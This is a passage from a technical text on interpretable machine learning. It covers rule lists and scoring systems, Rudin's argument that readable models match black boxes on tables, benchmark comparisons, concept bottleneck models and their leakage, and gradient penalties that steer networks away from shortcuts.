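A rule list is a short chain of conditions, and the first one that applies decides the prediction. Elaine Angelino, Cynthia Rudin and colleagues developed CORELS, a program that searches for the best rule list. One list it found predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest.

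CORELS minimises

$$\text{share of wrong predictions} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the predictions to be included. The program can't try every possible list because there are far too many, so it calculates a limit on how good any extension of a partial list could be. If that limit is worse than the best complete list found so far, it discards every extension at once. This lets it prove that its final list is the best possible using the conditions it was given.

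A scoring system gives whole-number points for a few conditions. For example, doctors use a score called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of seizures in hospital patients from features of a brain-wave recording and the patient's history. Its formula is approximately

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,3 - \text{points}}}$$

so no points mean a risk of about 5%, three points mean 50% and five mean 88%. People used to make such scores by fitting a weighted sum and rounding the weights, but rounding can spoil the balance between them. Newer methods search directly for the whole numbers that predict best.

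### Rudin's claim about accuracy

Rudin argues that complex models often do not perform significantly better than simple, readable ones on structured data (tables whose columns have a meaning) once people have prepared the features well. According to INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, she argued in a 2026 keynote that the trade-off between accuracy and readability is unnecessary and often simply wrong. She also objects to unfaithful explanations, but that is a separate issue from which model predicts better.

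Her recidivism case concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess defendants. The rule list above was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. Matching COMPAS is a low bar, because Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that it was right for about 65% of these defendants, while a formula that used only age and the number of past convictions was right for 67%.

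*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2017), by Jiaming Zeng, Berk Ustun and Rudin, is better evidence because it compares models trained on the same data, the records of more than 33,000 released prisoners. Among the readable models, a penalised weighted sum was at least as accurate as boosted trees, and scoring systems were also competitive. But decision trees, which people often choose for their readability, did poorly when grown with two standard programs.

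The credit case comes from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants received about 10,000 applications for loans secured on a home and had to build a black-box model and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that groups the 23 features into ten smaller scores, and reported that it was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried. One of the 23 features is a summary of the applicant's risk calculated outside the dataset, so the readable model's predictions depend partly on a calculation it does not show.

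The recorded features predict the outcome poorly in both cases. Such noise gives restricted models an advantage, as the crossover formula for least squares showed, so these cases are weak evidence of how well restricted models do on tables with less noise.

### Many models that fit about equally well

Rudin also has a general reason to expect accurate readable models. Let $L(f)$ be the loss of model $f$, and $L_{\min}$ the lowest loss that any model of the chosen kind achieves. The Rashomon set is

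$$\{\, f : L(f) \le L_{\min} + \epsilon \,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a loss too small to care about. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, at least one of its members is likely to be readable.

Overlapping features are one reason that the set can be large. Suppose the money a lender loses depends on income, with a noise variance of 1, and that income and spending have a correlation of 0.99. If both have a variance of 1 and an average of zero, replacing income with spending raises the expected squared error by

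$$2(1 - 0.99) = 0.02$$

The error goes from 1.00 to 1.02. The two models have almost the same accuracy but use completely different evidence.

Liyanage and Thayasivam provide a practical example with EBMs that predict from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They searched for settings that combined a high AUC with similar predictions for men and women. The average size of the contribution from sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14, while the AUC went only from 0.929 to 0.928. (The records also list some people as husbands or wives, so the second model can still use sex indirectly.)

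A large Rashomon set does not necessarily contain a readable model. Suppose a borrower defaults whenever an odd number of three yes-or-no features are "yes", and all combinations are equally common. No single feature or pair of features helps to predict default, so an additive model with pairwise terms can do no better than guessing. A vast number of parameter settings would let a neural network reproduce the rule exactly, but no such additive model comes close to any of these networks. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr prove in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* that accurate simple models exist under certain conditions, but one condition is that simple models can approximate the complex ones well, which is usually the point in dispute.

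Even when a readable model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. The argument is also no reason to trust what the model appears to show about the world, because another model that fits equally well may use different features. For example, models with and without the asthma term could fit the pneumonia records equally well.

### Comparisons on many tables

Researchers claimed that simple models do nearly as well as complex ones long before Rudin did. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. Whether the remaining difference matters depends on the use, since a lender with a million loans may care about a gain that a small clinic would ignore.

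Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tables, using 68,500 training runs. They judged readability themselves by examining the models' plots. They conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A few ties or wins by additive models are enough to refute a strict trade-off, in which the readable model always loses, but additive models could still be slightly worse on average. Twenty tables are also too few to detect a modest disadvantage reliably. If black boxes won on 70% of all tables, they would win 14 of 20 on average, but they would also win at least 14 about 6% of the time if the two methods were equally good.

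TabArena, a continually updated public benchmark, has more datasets and stronger competitors. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected its 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. They tried up to 201 settings for each model, then averaged several versions of it to get the best performance. The benchmark uses Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. A random forest with default settings is set at 1000. The later ratings in the table come from Codesota's web page *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied them from the official leaderboard on 10 June 2026. The last column converts the gaps between those ratings into expected wins.

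| Model | Rating at launch, 2025 | Rating, June 2026 | Expected wins against the EBM, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | not yet released | 1673 | 91% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 1433 | 72% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1489 | 1417 | 70% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1446 | 1375 | 64% |
| EBM | 1292 | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1201 | 1171 | 36% |

Ratings depend on which other models are on the leaderboard, so the fall in LightGBM's lead over EBMs from 240 points to 161 is not good evidence that EBMs have improved. Averaging the probabilities of several EBMs also produces a model that is no longer exactly a sum of curves. Without averaging, though, the gap at launch was about the same, with the EBM rated 1236 and the best boosted trees 1475.

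These results are evidence against the claim that readable models perform as well as others on tabular data. EBMs usually lose to boosted trees, and they lose even more often to the newest version of TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. But Elo ratings don't account for the size of each win. AUCs from four of the datasets, again after tuning and averaging, show how much the margins vary.

| Task | Logistic regression | EBM | Best boosted trees |
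|---|---|---|---|
| Component failures in trucks | 0.989 | 0.991 | 0.992 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 |
| Hospital readmission with diabetes | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| Employees' access to company resources | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

On the bank data, replacing logistic regression's straight lines with curves and pairwise terms gave about 94% of the improvement that boosted trees gave. In the last row, the EBM did worse than logistic regression, which has a more restricted form, so the additive form cannot fully explain the EBM's poor result. That dataset consists largely of codes for managers, departments and resources, and CatBoost has special methods for categories with many values.

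EBMs can also outperform models that are harder to read. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy where interactions among many features dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. For a small set of heart-disease records, Liyanage and Thayasivam list AUCs from the EBM software's documentation of 0.898 for an EBM and 0.851 for XGBoost. Their own EBM scored 0.887, above the XGBoost figure but slightly below the 0.895 listed for logistic regression.

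Rudin argues that a readable model helps people find errors in the data and improve the features, so that the next version predicts better. TabArena cannot measure that benefit because it compares models on fixed tables, and nobody designs new features for it. It also excludes tables where the test data come from a later period or a different group, which is another condition that matters to her argument. Its results do show that an analyst who only wants the most accurate predictions from a given table should usually not choose an EBM, although the loss in accuracy is often small.

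### Which readable form to choose

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Nine predict amounts and were tested on 137 datasets, and seven predict yes-or-no outcomes and were tested on the other 79. Four methods, including the EBM, are counted in both groups. The comparison included no boosted or neural black boxes, so it cannot show whether readable models are less accurate than black boxes.

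It does show that the choice of readable form matters when the outcome is an amount. EBMs ranked first, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly worse in a direct comparison. Plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no outcomes, the EBM led slightly, and most of the other methods were hard to rank. A lender could therefore lose a lot of accuracy by predicting its losses with a weighted sum, even if a sum of curves would have lost little.

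The experiment also included a program that searches for the best small decision tree. Its trees had fewer branches than those from the usual method, and their accuracy was only slightly lower, but training took about a hundred times as long. Billa and colleagues compared model sizes only within a family of models. They had no common measure of whether a formula with ten terms is easier to read than a tree with ten branches.

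### How much a person can read

An additive model keeps the same form as features are added, but it takes longer to read. Caruana's 2015 paper also fitted an additive model to hospital readmissions with nearly 4,000 features. At one minute per curve, a doctor would need about 66 hours to look at them all. A single prediction is easier to examine, because software can sort the features' contributions by size. However, a list of the five largest contributions explains the prediction poorly if hundreds of small ones together outweigh them.

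The curves can also be misleading when someone reads them separately. If income and spending almost always rise together, a model can give one a steep rise and the other a steep fall that nearly cancels it. Pairwise terms create a similar problem even without correlated features, because for any function $h$,

$$f_1(x_1) + f_{12}(x_1, x_2) = [f_1(x_1) + h(x_1)] + [f_{12}(x_1, x_2) - h(x_1)]$$

Both sides give identical predictions, but their curves for $x_1$ differ. Software can remove this ambiguity by requiring the pairwise term to average zero along each feature, so that everything attributable to one feature goes into that feature's curve. Readers have to know about this convention.

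Some researchers use "interpretable" for models that few people could follow. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) apply the term "fully interpretable" to a neural network whose prediction is a weighted sum of learned features, each of which they try to describe with a short rule. An average decision uses 115 active features on a dataset of forest types, 19 on a credit dataset and about three on a dataset of spam emails. The rules also describe the features only partly. One rule in their census example picks out unmarried people aged 22 or under who work at most 32 hours a week, but it covers only 38% of the training cases that strongly activate its feature. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and that the model uses some features that have no rule at all, so a reader can follow the final sum without fully understanding the features in it.

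A similar question arises for attempts to make TabPFN and its relatives readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed the last stage of such a model so that each prediction is a weighted average of past outcomes:

$$\hat y = \sum_i w_i y_i$$

A lender could see which past borrowers led to a 27% risk and how much each one counted. On 55 datasets, the method performed about as well as existing models of this type. But a transformer still determines which borrowers count as similar, and people can't see how. The list is also not much help if the weight is spread over a thousand borrowers. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, which uses a pretrained transformer to produce the curves of an additive model. This keeps the opaque computation out of the prediction, since people can read and check the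 curves without knowing how the transformer generated them.

### Images and text

The case for using readable models on tables depends on each column having a meaning of its own, which a pixel lacks. A model that adds up one curve per pixel gives each position a fixed role, so it cannot recognise a dog that has moved to another part of the photograph. In 1998 Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that a weighted sum of pixels misclassified 12% of handwritten digits, whereas the convolutional network LeNet-5 misclassified about 1%. Replacing the weights with curves would hardly have helped, because most pixels in those images are nearly black or nearly white.

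Text is closer to tabular data when the task depends mainly on which words appear. For the spam emails, whose columns are mostly word frequencies, Elhadri and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.921 for logistic regression and 0.957 for XGBoost. A model that adds up one contribution per word cannot handle tasks that depend on word order, because it gives "the bank sued the borrower" and "the borrower sued the bank" the same score.

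## Models that predict through human-named concepts

One way to make a model of photographs more readable is to train a neural network to turn the pixels into quantities that people have named, such as "striped chest" for a bird, and to predict the species from those. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this idea, which researchers had tried on faces and animals in 2009 before ordinary networks overtook it in accuracy. A concept bottleneck model has the form

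$$\hat y = f(g(x))$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $g$ is a neural network that predicts the concepts, and $f$ predicts the answer from the concepts alone. The concepts are the bottleneck, because everything $f$ learns about the photograph has to pass through them.

Engineers wrote formulas for edges and mel frequencies, but here people supply only concept names and labelled examples, and the network learns to recognise the concepts. The resulting model is only partly readable. If $f$, which predicts the species from the concepts, is a weighted sum, a user can see that the model chose a species because it detected a striped chest. The user cannot see why it detected the stripes, because $g$, which detects the concepts, is still a black box.

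### Three ways to train the two parts

Each training example needs a photograph, a label for every concept and the right answer. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, and $f$ learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. When the model is in use, $f$ receives $g$'s predictions instead, including kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data. Sequential training avoids this mismatch by training $g$ first and then training $f$ on $g$'s predictions, so $f$ can learn to give less weight to a concept that $g$ often gets wrong.

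Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big)$$

The first term measures the error in the answer, the second adds up the errors in the concepts $c_j$, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is an ordinary network whose inner values need not match any concept. If $\lambda$ is very large, the result approaches sequential training. At values in between, training can move a concept's value away from its label if that improves the answer.

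Engineers must also choose whether to give $f$ the log-odds that $g$ computes for each concept or convert them to probabilities first. Log-odds seem to make joint training easier. Koh and colleagues' joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds with log-odds and 22.4% with probabilities. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different network on the same photographs and found a similar difference, with error rates of 21.25% for log-odds and 24.65% for probabilities.

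### Correcting a concept by hand

Suppose $f$ computes this score for one species and converts it into a probability:

$$s = -2 + 3(\text{striped chest}) + 1(\text{white throat}) - 2(\text{plain sides})$$

For one photograph, $g$ gives the three concepts the values 0.1, 1 and 0. The score is $-2 + 0.3 + 1 - 0 = -0.7$, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.33. A birdwatcher sees that the chest in the photograph is striped and changes 0.1 to 1. This raises the score to 2 and the probability to about 0.88. Researchers call such a correction a test-time intervention. It needs no retraining, and the user only has to recognise a striped chest, which is easier than recognising one of 200 species.

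An intervention changes a value inside the model, and that value need not correspond to a cause in the world. In Koh and colleagues' example of an arthritic knee, entering the true amount of swelling can make the predicted severity more accurate, even if reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

A "yes" with complete certainty has infinite log-odds, so Koh and colleagues replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of the concept's values in training, and a "no" with the 5th percentile.

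They simulated an expert's corrections by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the recorded labels. On knee x-rays, the task was to predict a four-level grade of arthritis from ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. Correcting just two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The independently trained model was the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, as expected from its training, but without corrections it was slightly less accurate than the others. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, replacing every concept with its true value slightly increased the error, because the model's inner values had become too different from the concepts they were named after.

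These simulations are optimistic, since a real expert would sometimes get a concept wrong.

### Accuracy with a complete set of concepts

A set of concepts is complete if their true values are enough to determine the answer. The standard bird dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and Koh and colleagues used 112 of its attributes. The labels for single photographs are noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled that way. This makes the set complete by construction, because each species then has its own fixed list of attributes.

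In tests from 2020, requiring models to predict through human-named concepts reduced accuracy somewhat on birds but not on x-rays. An unrestricted network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for joint training and about 24% for the other two methods. On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models had a typical error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for the unrestricted network. The sequential model was as accurate as the unrestricted network when trained on about a quarter of the x-rays.

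Koh and colleagues explain how concepts could reduce the need for data with a simplified case in which all the relationships are linear. If there are $d$ inputs and $k$ concepts, and the answer and the concepts have noise variances $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$, then with many examples

$$\frac{\text{excess error with concepts}}{\text{excess error without}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_C^2}$$

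With 100 inputs, 10 concepts and noise variances of 4 for the answer and 1 for the concepts, the ratio is at most 0.28. As in the earlier least-squares example, the gain comes from estimating fewer weights from the noisy answers.

Several later papers used the same bird photographs, including *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the percentage of birds that each paper's models identified correctly.

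| Source | Unrestricted network | Range of concept-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | 82.5 | 75.7–80.1 |
| Kalampalikis and colleagues | 74.9 | 67.0–74.4 |
| Galliamov and colleagues | 91.9 | 63.9–77.8 |
| Marcou and colleagues | 68.6 | 69.6–71.8 |

The unrestricted networks vary far more in accuracy than the concept-based models do. Marcou and colleagues' concept-based models beat their unrestricted network, but that network was 23 points less accurate than the one Galliamov and colleagues used. Whether concepts seem to reduce accuracy on birds therefore depends heavily on which unrestricted network is used for comparison. For identifying the species alone, the strongest unrestricted network in the table is much more accurate than any of the concept-based models.

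On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal with 85 concepts, the gap is smaller. Marcou and colleagues report 92.9% for the unrestricted network and 92.3% for a model that passes on only a yes or no for each concept. Galliamov and colleagues report 89.3% for the unrestricted network and between 82.3% and 88.6% for the concept-based models.

Concepts can also help when the test data differ from the training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unrestricted network's error was 62.7%, while the joint model's was 48.2%. Many species have black wings, so the training images showed black wings against many backgrounds, and the joint model was less likely to associate them with a particular one. Koh and colleagues do not expect every set of concepts to have this effect.

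### Accuracy when concepts are missing

Outside benchmarks, usually nobody knows every concept that matters. Marcou and colleagues simulated this by cutting the bird concepts from 112 to 22 and the animal concepts from 85 to 9. They compared a strict bottleneck, which passes on only yes-or-no concepts, with two more permissive designs. One represents each concept as an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. The other adds a side channel, or residual, of unnamed values that $g$ can use for anything. The figures are percentages of correct predictions.

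| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted network | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Strict bottleneck | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Concepts and unnamed values | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Weighted sum of true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |

With missing concepts, the strict bottleneck lost more than 20 points on both datasets, and the permissive designs lost little. (The unrestricted network does not use concepts, so its own drop of four points on birds must come from some other difference between the experiments, and smaller differences between the first two columns mean little.)

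Missing information only partly explains the strict bottleneck's loss on birds, since the last row shows that 22 true concepts identify 85% of them. Wrong concept predictions probably do more damage when there are fewer concepts, because the others no longer make up for a wrong one. The true labels also include facts about the species that a photograph may not show, such as the colour of a hidden wing.

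### What the labels cost

The bird dataset labels each photograph with 312 attributes, or about 3.7 million labels in all. Labelling whole classes takes much less work. The animal dataset describes each of its 50 classes once, which takes 4,250 values instead of the 3.2 million needed to label all 37,322 photographs. But a class label describes the typical animal, so a model trained on such labels may learn to predict a striped chest for a bird whose chest is hidden. It could do this by recognising the species first and inferring the attributes from it, which reverses the intended order.

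Paying for concept labels can be worthwhile if examples are expensive. On the knee x-rays, models trained with concepts needed about a quarter as many examples as models trained without them. The labels therefore save money if labelling the ten concepts on an x-ray costs less than three times as much as obtaining the x-ray and its grade. Koh and colleagues suggest this may often hold in medicine, where a new example can require an invasive procedure but a doctor already has to look at the image.

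A language model can also draw up the list of concepts, and a model that matches pictures with text can then label each photograph. This removes most of the manual work. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than unrestricted ones, which suggests that the generated concepts are incomplete too. The approach also needs concepts that people can express in words and a labelling model that can recognise them, so it may not work for a rare disease or an unusual type of scan.

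Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 64 concepts that GPT-3 wrote for small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their bottleneck model predicted these concepts with 84.8% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for concepts of birds and 98.1% for animals. The photographs differ as well as the labels, so the comparison does not show that GPT-3 caused the lower accuracy. With machine labels, concept accuracy measures agreement with the labelling model, even where that model is wrong. If it marks a chest as striped whenever there are stripes anywhere in the picture, a bottleneck model can copy that mistake and score perfectly.

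### How a concept's value can contain more than the concept

Suppose two species both have striped chests, and a model's only concept is "striped chest". The concept's true value is the same for both species, so it can't be used to distinguish them. But in joint training, $g$ could learn to output 0.90 for the first species and 0.99 for the second. Both values round to "yes", so the concept accuracy is perfect. If $f$ computes the score $100(c - 0.95)$ from the concept's value $c$, it gives the second species a probability of less than 1% when $c = 0.90$ and 98% when $c = 0.99$. The model then classifies both species correctly, although its explanation, a striped chest, is the same for both.

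This is called leakage, in which a concept's predicted value carries information about the answer beyond what the concept means. Leakage also interferes with corrections. A birdwatcher sees a bird of the first species, confirms that its chest is striped, and sets the value to 1. This accurate correction makes the prediction wrong, because it raises the probability of the second species to 99%.

Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as accuracy above the best possible from true concepts:

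$$\Lambda = \max(\text{accuracy of the model} - \text{best accuracy from true concepts},\; 0)$$

One experiment used pictures of ten types of clothing and eight concepts, such as "tops" and "shoes". T-shirts, pullovers and shirts are all tops, so the concepts cannot separate them, and a model given only the true concepts can reach at most 60% accuracy. The ordinary bottleneck model scored 91.19%, so $\Lambda$, the gap between the two, was about 31 points. Correcting more of the model's concepts lowered its accuracy towards 60%.

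They could prevent this by specifying which concepts may affect which types of clothing. With those restrictions, accuracy was about 57% and $\Lambda$ was zero. Adding a side channel brought accuracy back to 92.43%. During training, they randomly switched off the side channel so the model would not rely on it where the concepts were enough.

A model can have leakage even when $\Lambda$ is zero. With a complete set of concepts, the best possible accuracy is 100%, so no model can exceed it, however much extra information its concepts contain. Even with an incomplete set, mistakes in the predicted concepts can hide the gain from leakage.

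### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trace leakage to the training loss, which requires each value to be enough to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information. In the worst case, a single value could encode the entire photograph and still meet this requirement.

To measure the extra information, they withheld some known attributes of each image and trained a classifier to guess them, first from the true concepts alone and then with the model's inner values added. In pictures of single objects, the model's task was to name the object's shape. Adding the inner values of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 28% of the uncertainty about the object's horizontal position, compared with 35% for an unrestricted network. It also removed 7% of the uncertainty about the object's vertical position, which was irrelevant to the task.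 On birds, the bottleneck model and the unrestricted network kept the same small amount of extra information (3.8%).

Their remedy is another penalty, which pulls each concept's log-odds towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. In the two-species example, the values 0.90 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of 2.2 and 4.6. The penalty would pull both towards 3, a probability of 0.95, so $f$ could no longer distinguish the species.

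A strong penalty removed the information about horizontal position, but accuracy in naming shapes fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. The true concepts contained little information about shape, so nearly all of the original accuracy had come from leakage. Accuracy fell less where the concepts were more informative, from 77.6% to 73.5% on birds and from 91.1% to 88.7% on animals.

Galliamov and colleagues also penalise extra information in the concepts, but their penalty raised accuracy on birds for every type of bottleneck model they tried, for example from 70.8% to 72.7% for an ordinary joint model. The two results are compatible, because a mild penalty can reduce overfitting while a severe one removes information needed to predict the answer. Almudévar and colleagues' model also scored slightly higher on birds with the weakest penalty than with none.

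The title of Almudévar and colleagues' paper is too broad a claim, because it does not hold for independent training. With this method, $f$ learns only from true labels, which are all 0 or 1. It therefore cannot learn to use a difference between 0.90 and 0.99, and training does not reward $g$ for producing one.

### Whether some leakage is worth having

Critics of leakage argue that it makes the stated reason for a prediction incomplete and the effect of a correction unpredictable. It may also let a model use accidental patterns in the training data that fail elsewhere. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can do harm but rejects the aim of eliminating it. He argues that concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice and that few people will use a much less accurate model, so the model must get the missing information from somewhere.

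He calls leakage benign if the extra values contain the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept is in the part that a correction changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer after every concept has been set to its true value. The model then has to learn to use the corrected concepts and the extra values together.

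He tested this on birds with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed values. The model identified 73.31% of the birds, compared with 47.61% for an independently trained bottleneck, and recognised the concepts about as well. It also became more accurate as he corrected concepts. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, compared with 2.01 without the extra loss term. Two independent bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45.

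This is good evidence that a leaky model can respond properly to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model from its concepts. The five largest weights may agree while hundreds of smaller weights on unnamed values determine many of the predictions. Most of the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from something other than the 22 predicted concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when concepts are incomplete, no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions, so a partial explanation from an accurate model is better. This overlooks the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining the right answer. If a strict bottleneck uses only "striped chest" and "white throat", those two concepts fully account for $f$'s prediction, even when it is wrong because a third concept was missing. In a leaky model, the user cannot tell how much of the prediction the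 named concepts account for. A lender that must give an applicant the actual reason for a refusal therefore has grounds to prefer the strict model, though a birdwatcher probably does not.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's loss term covers the case where someone corrects every concept. A busy expert is more likely to correct one or two, which can make a prediction worse even without leakage. For example, the earlier bird score might be applied to a bird of a different species, with a striped chest, no white throat and plain sides. Here $g$ misses both the stripes and the plain sides and gives all three concepts the value 0.

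| Step | Score | Probability of the species |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | −2 | 12% |
| Striped chest corrected to 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Plain sides also corrected to 1 | −1 | 27% |

The two mistakes had cancelled out. After the first correction the model names the wrong species, and only the second puts this right.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026) that a correction can increase a model's expected error by any amount, even when the model comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage. This can happen because $f$ may have learned to predict well from a mistaken concept combined with the unnamed values. A correction changes the concept but not the unnamed values, which can produce a combination $f$ has not learned to handle. Espinosa Zarlenga, one of the co-authors, had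 already written that the two conditions could not guarantee useful corrections by themselves, since the outcome also depends on $f$.

In their experiments on birds, they drew 80 different sets of 50 concepts and trained three models on each set, all with unnamed values. Fifty concepts can be corrected in more than a thousand trillion combinations, so they corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. They called an order harmful if the average loss ever rose above its level before the first correction.

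With Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the loss on average, but 91.2% of the orders were harmful at some point. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any increase in the loss when one more concept is corrected:

$$\max\big(\text{loss after the correction} - \text{loss before it},\; 0\big)$$

During training, they applied it to randomly chosen corrections at every stage. The share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and accuracy barely changed, at 78.1% instead of 78.2%. Harm was more common when the chosen concepts left more of the answer unexplained.

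The harm was smaller than the 91.2% figure suggests, because an order counted as harmful however small the increase in loss. At the worst point of an order, the loss had risen by an average of 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone and 0.0004 with the new penalty added. But these averages cover many photographs, so a correction that helps overall can still worsen the prediction for a particular bird.

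Marcou and colleagues' model learns how the unnamed values vary with the concepts, so correcting a concept also shifts the unnamed values related to it. When the model identified bird species with 22 named concepts, accuracy rose above 90% once all the concepts were correct. This depended on training the model with corrected concepts. When they left that out and allowed 500 unnamed values, correcting the concepts hardly changed the accuracy, because the model had learned to predict the species without them.

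## Training a model to use the right evidence

Clinicians who distrusted the asthma term in the pneumonia model could delete it. A neural network that reads x-rays has no single term to delete, because its response to a misleading cue depends on millions of parameters. Instead, people can mark the evidence that the network should not use and penalize it during training for using that evidence.

### Shortcuts in chest x-rays

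Shortcut learning happens when a model predicts from a cue that accompanies the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. They note related problems in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, and suggest that shortcut learning may be common to animals, people and machines.

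In 2020, several groups reported networks that could accurately recognise COVID-19 in chest x-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined such networks with post-hoc explanations and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The networks failed in new hospitals. The data encouraged this reliance because many datasets took x-rays of infected patients from one source and x-rays of uninfected patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

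Such a cue can be as simple as the patient's position or text printed on the image. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives both examples and warns that adding data does not necessarily help, which makes sense if the new images come from the same sources. Testing on held-out images from those sources will not expose the problem either. DeGrave and colleagues write that even a test at another hospital is not enough, because the same shortcut may work there.

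### A penalty on the gradient

A pixel's gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Maps of these gradients are a common post-hoc explanation, since a large gradient means that the output is sensitive to that pixel. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used the gradients as a training signal. A person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

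$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log p_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} A_{nd}\,\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for wrong answers, the second penalises wrong reasons, and the third keeps the parameters $\theta$ small. Here $p_{nk}$ is the predicted probability that example $n$ belongs to class $k$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the person has marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The second term grows when the prediction is sensitive to a marked input. It is zero for an example with no marked inputs, so people don't have to annotate all the data.

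The penalty makes gradients small on irrelevant inputs but does not require them to be large on relevant ones. A good model can have small gradients everywhere on an image it classifies with confidence, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty to deleting the inputs marked irrelevant, because people's marks may be imprecise.

The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose. Engineers usually try several values and keep the one that gives the highest accuracy on validation data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this method would favour a weak penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms have similar sizes.

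### Digits with a decoy

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding a small grey patch to a random corner of each image. In the training images, the patch had the shade $255 - 25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a 0 had a white patch and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random.

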